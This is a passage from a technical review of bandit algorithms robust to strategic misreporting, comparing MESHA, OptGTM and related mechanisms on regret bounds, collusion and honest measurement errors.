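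In this case, users are indifferent between lying and telling the truth. To make the truth strictly better, the paper's condition requires at least one more arm than there are contexts. The mechanism also assumes that users judge the arms by the learner's estimates, so a patient who knows a drug has worked badly for her before may still want to lie.

Regret is of order log T, but the proof covers only two contexts, with normally distributed priors and reward noise. The constants are large when the two contexts have different best arms. If both contexts are equally common and every gap between arms is 0.5, a single term of the bound is about 79,000 after a million rounds. In simulations with three, five and nine contexts, regret still grew more slowly than T, but it rose faster with the number of contexts than the regret of Thompson sampling with honest users did.

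### Finding the best arm in a fixed number of trials

Sometimes the learner only needs to make one good choice at the end. *MESHA* (Li and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of a company that can hold T interviews before hiring one of K candidates. Each candidate wants to be hired and may falsify their profile.

Standard methods for this problem use the reported features to decide which arms to try, so false reports can mislead them. Suppose, in a simplified version of one of their examples, that there is a single feature whose true weight is 1. The best arm truthfully reports a feature of 0.5, while a rival with a feature of 0.45 reports 0.9. The standard method tries only the arm with the larger reported feature, because that gives the most precise estimate of the weight. It receives a reward of 0.45 for a reported 0.9, so it estimates a weight of 0.5 and predicts a reward of 0.25 for the best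 arm. The rival's reports match its rewards perfectly under this wrong weight, so a grim trigger does not detect the false reports.

MESHA therefore gives every remaining arm the same number of trials. With eight arms and 800 trials, it runs three stages with 33, 66 and 133 trials per arm. After each stage, it fits a separate model to each arm and removes any arm whose reported features predicted rewards that were too high. It then keeps the best of the remaining arms, up to half the number that started the stage.

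However, MESHA's trigger checks each stage with a model fitted to that same stage, which Kleine Buening and colleagues warn against. If an arm gives the same report throughout a stage and its total reward is positive, its fitted values can't add up to more than its rewards, so the trigger can never remove it, however false the report. The arm's estimate is its average reward, shrunk slightly by the ridge penalty. MESHA's protection therefore seems to come from trying each arm equally often and averaging its rewards separately, rather than from the threat of removal.

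Li and Zhong prove that the probability of choosing an arm that is worse than the best by ζ or more falls exponentially with T, in any equilibrium. But the theorem requires ζ to be at least

12d√(K log₂ K) log(1 + T)/√T

With eight arms and three features, a guarantee for ζ = 0.1 takes about 1.4 billion trials.

In simulations of this size, MESHA missed the best arm in 18.8% of runs with 60 trials and 5.6% with 800. OptGTM sometimes did about as well, but with 64 arms and 1,500 trials, MESHA's failure rate was about 11 percentage points lower. The misreports followed attacks that Li and Zhong designed, so the simulations don't show what self-interested arms would do against MESHA. The paper also says that OptGTM's guarantees assume each arm's reports fit some linear model exactly, but Kleine Buening and colleagues don't need this assumption for their main bound. They need it for honest arms,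 where it holds automatically, and for an optional stronger result.

### Bad luck, collusion and honest mistakes

An honest arm is unlikely to be removed through bad luck. Kleine Buening and colleagues put the probability at no more than about 1/T² over T rounds, whatever the other arms report. This bound holds for rewards between 0 and 1. If the reward noise has a standard deviation of 1, applying their inequality to every round gives about 1/T per arm, or 1 in 10,000 over 10,000 rounds. COBRA's guarantee against wrongful removal covers only the case where all arms are honest.

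Separate models also protect honest arms against collusion, since a group of liars can't distort another arm's estimates. The proofs for OptGTM imply that an honest arm loses at most order d√(KT) plays to all the others combined, even if they coordinate. But the regret bound assumes an equilibrium, in which no arm can gain by acting alone, so it doesn't cover every plan a group might agree on. Verma and colleagues assume that arms don't collude, and they list collusion among the cases where their test can fail.

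The threat of removal helps little if an arm doesn't respond to it. If the shoe seller never learns about the rule and always reports 1, the known-weights mechanism removes it after about 230 visits. The learner then shows boots to everyone and gets 0.6 clicks per visit, the same as without the rule. If the mechanism removes the boot seller too, the learner stops playing and earns nothing. For arms that never understate their value, the proofs limit the learner's loss while the best arm is still available, however the arms behave. They limit the loss from removing arms only in equilibrium.

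Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that arms never understate their value, but an arm can gain by doing so. In their example, one arm earns 0 and 1 in alternate rounds, while another always earns 0.25. If the first arm always reports 0.5, it wins every round instead of half of them, and its average reward matches its reports. The learner loses an average of 0.125 per round. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the records look the same as those of an arm whose expected reward is 0.5 in every round, so no test can detect the false reports.

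None of these papers analyses honest random errors in the reports, and the known-weights mechanism can remove an arm because of them. Suppose two arms each earn 0.5, and each arm's report is independently off by 0.1 or −0.1 because of measurement error. The learner picks the arm with the higher report, so the chosen arm's error averages 0.05 instead of zero. In a run of a million rounds, this bias will lead the learner to remove one of the two arms after about 22,000 plays.

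OptGTM tolerates more errors. If an arm's sensor always doubles its readings, the arm's own model learns weights half as large. The optional result by Kleine Buening and colleagues shows that OptGTM will almost certainly keep such an arm. The same argument should cover random errors if features and errors keep the same normal distributions and the model includes a constant. But a sensor that works for months and then starts to read too high produces the same records as a seller who starts to lie, and OptGTM cannot readmit an arm after its sensor is repaired.
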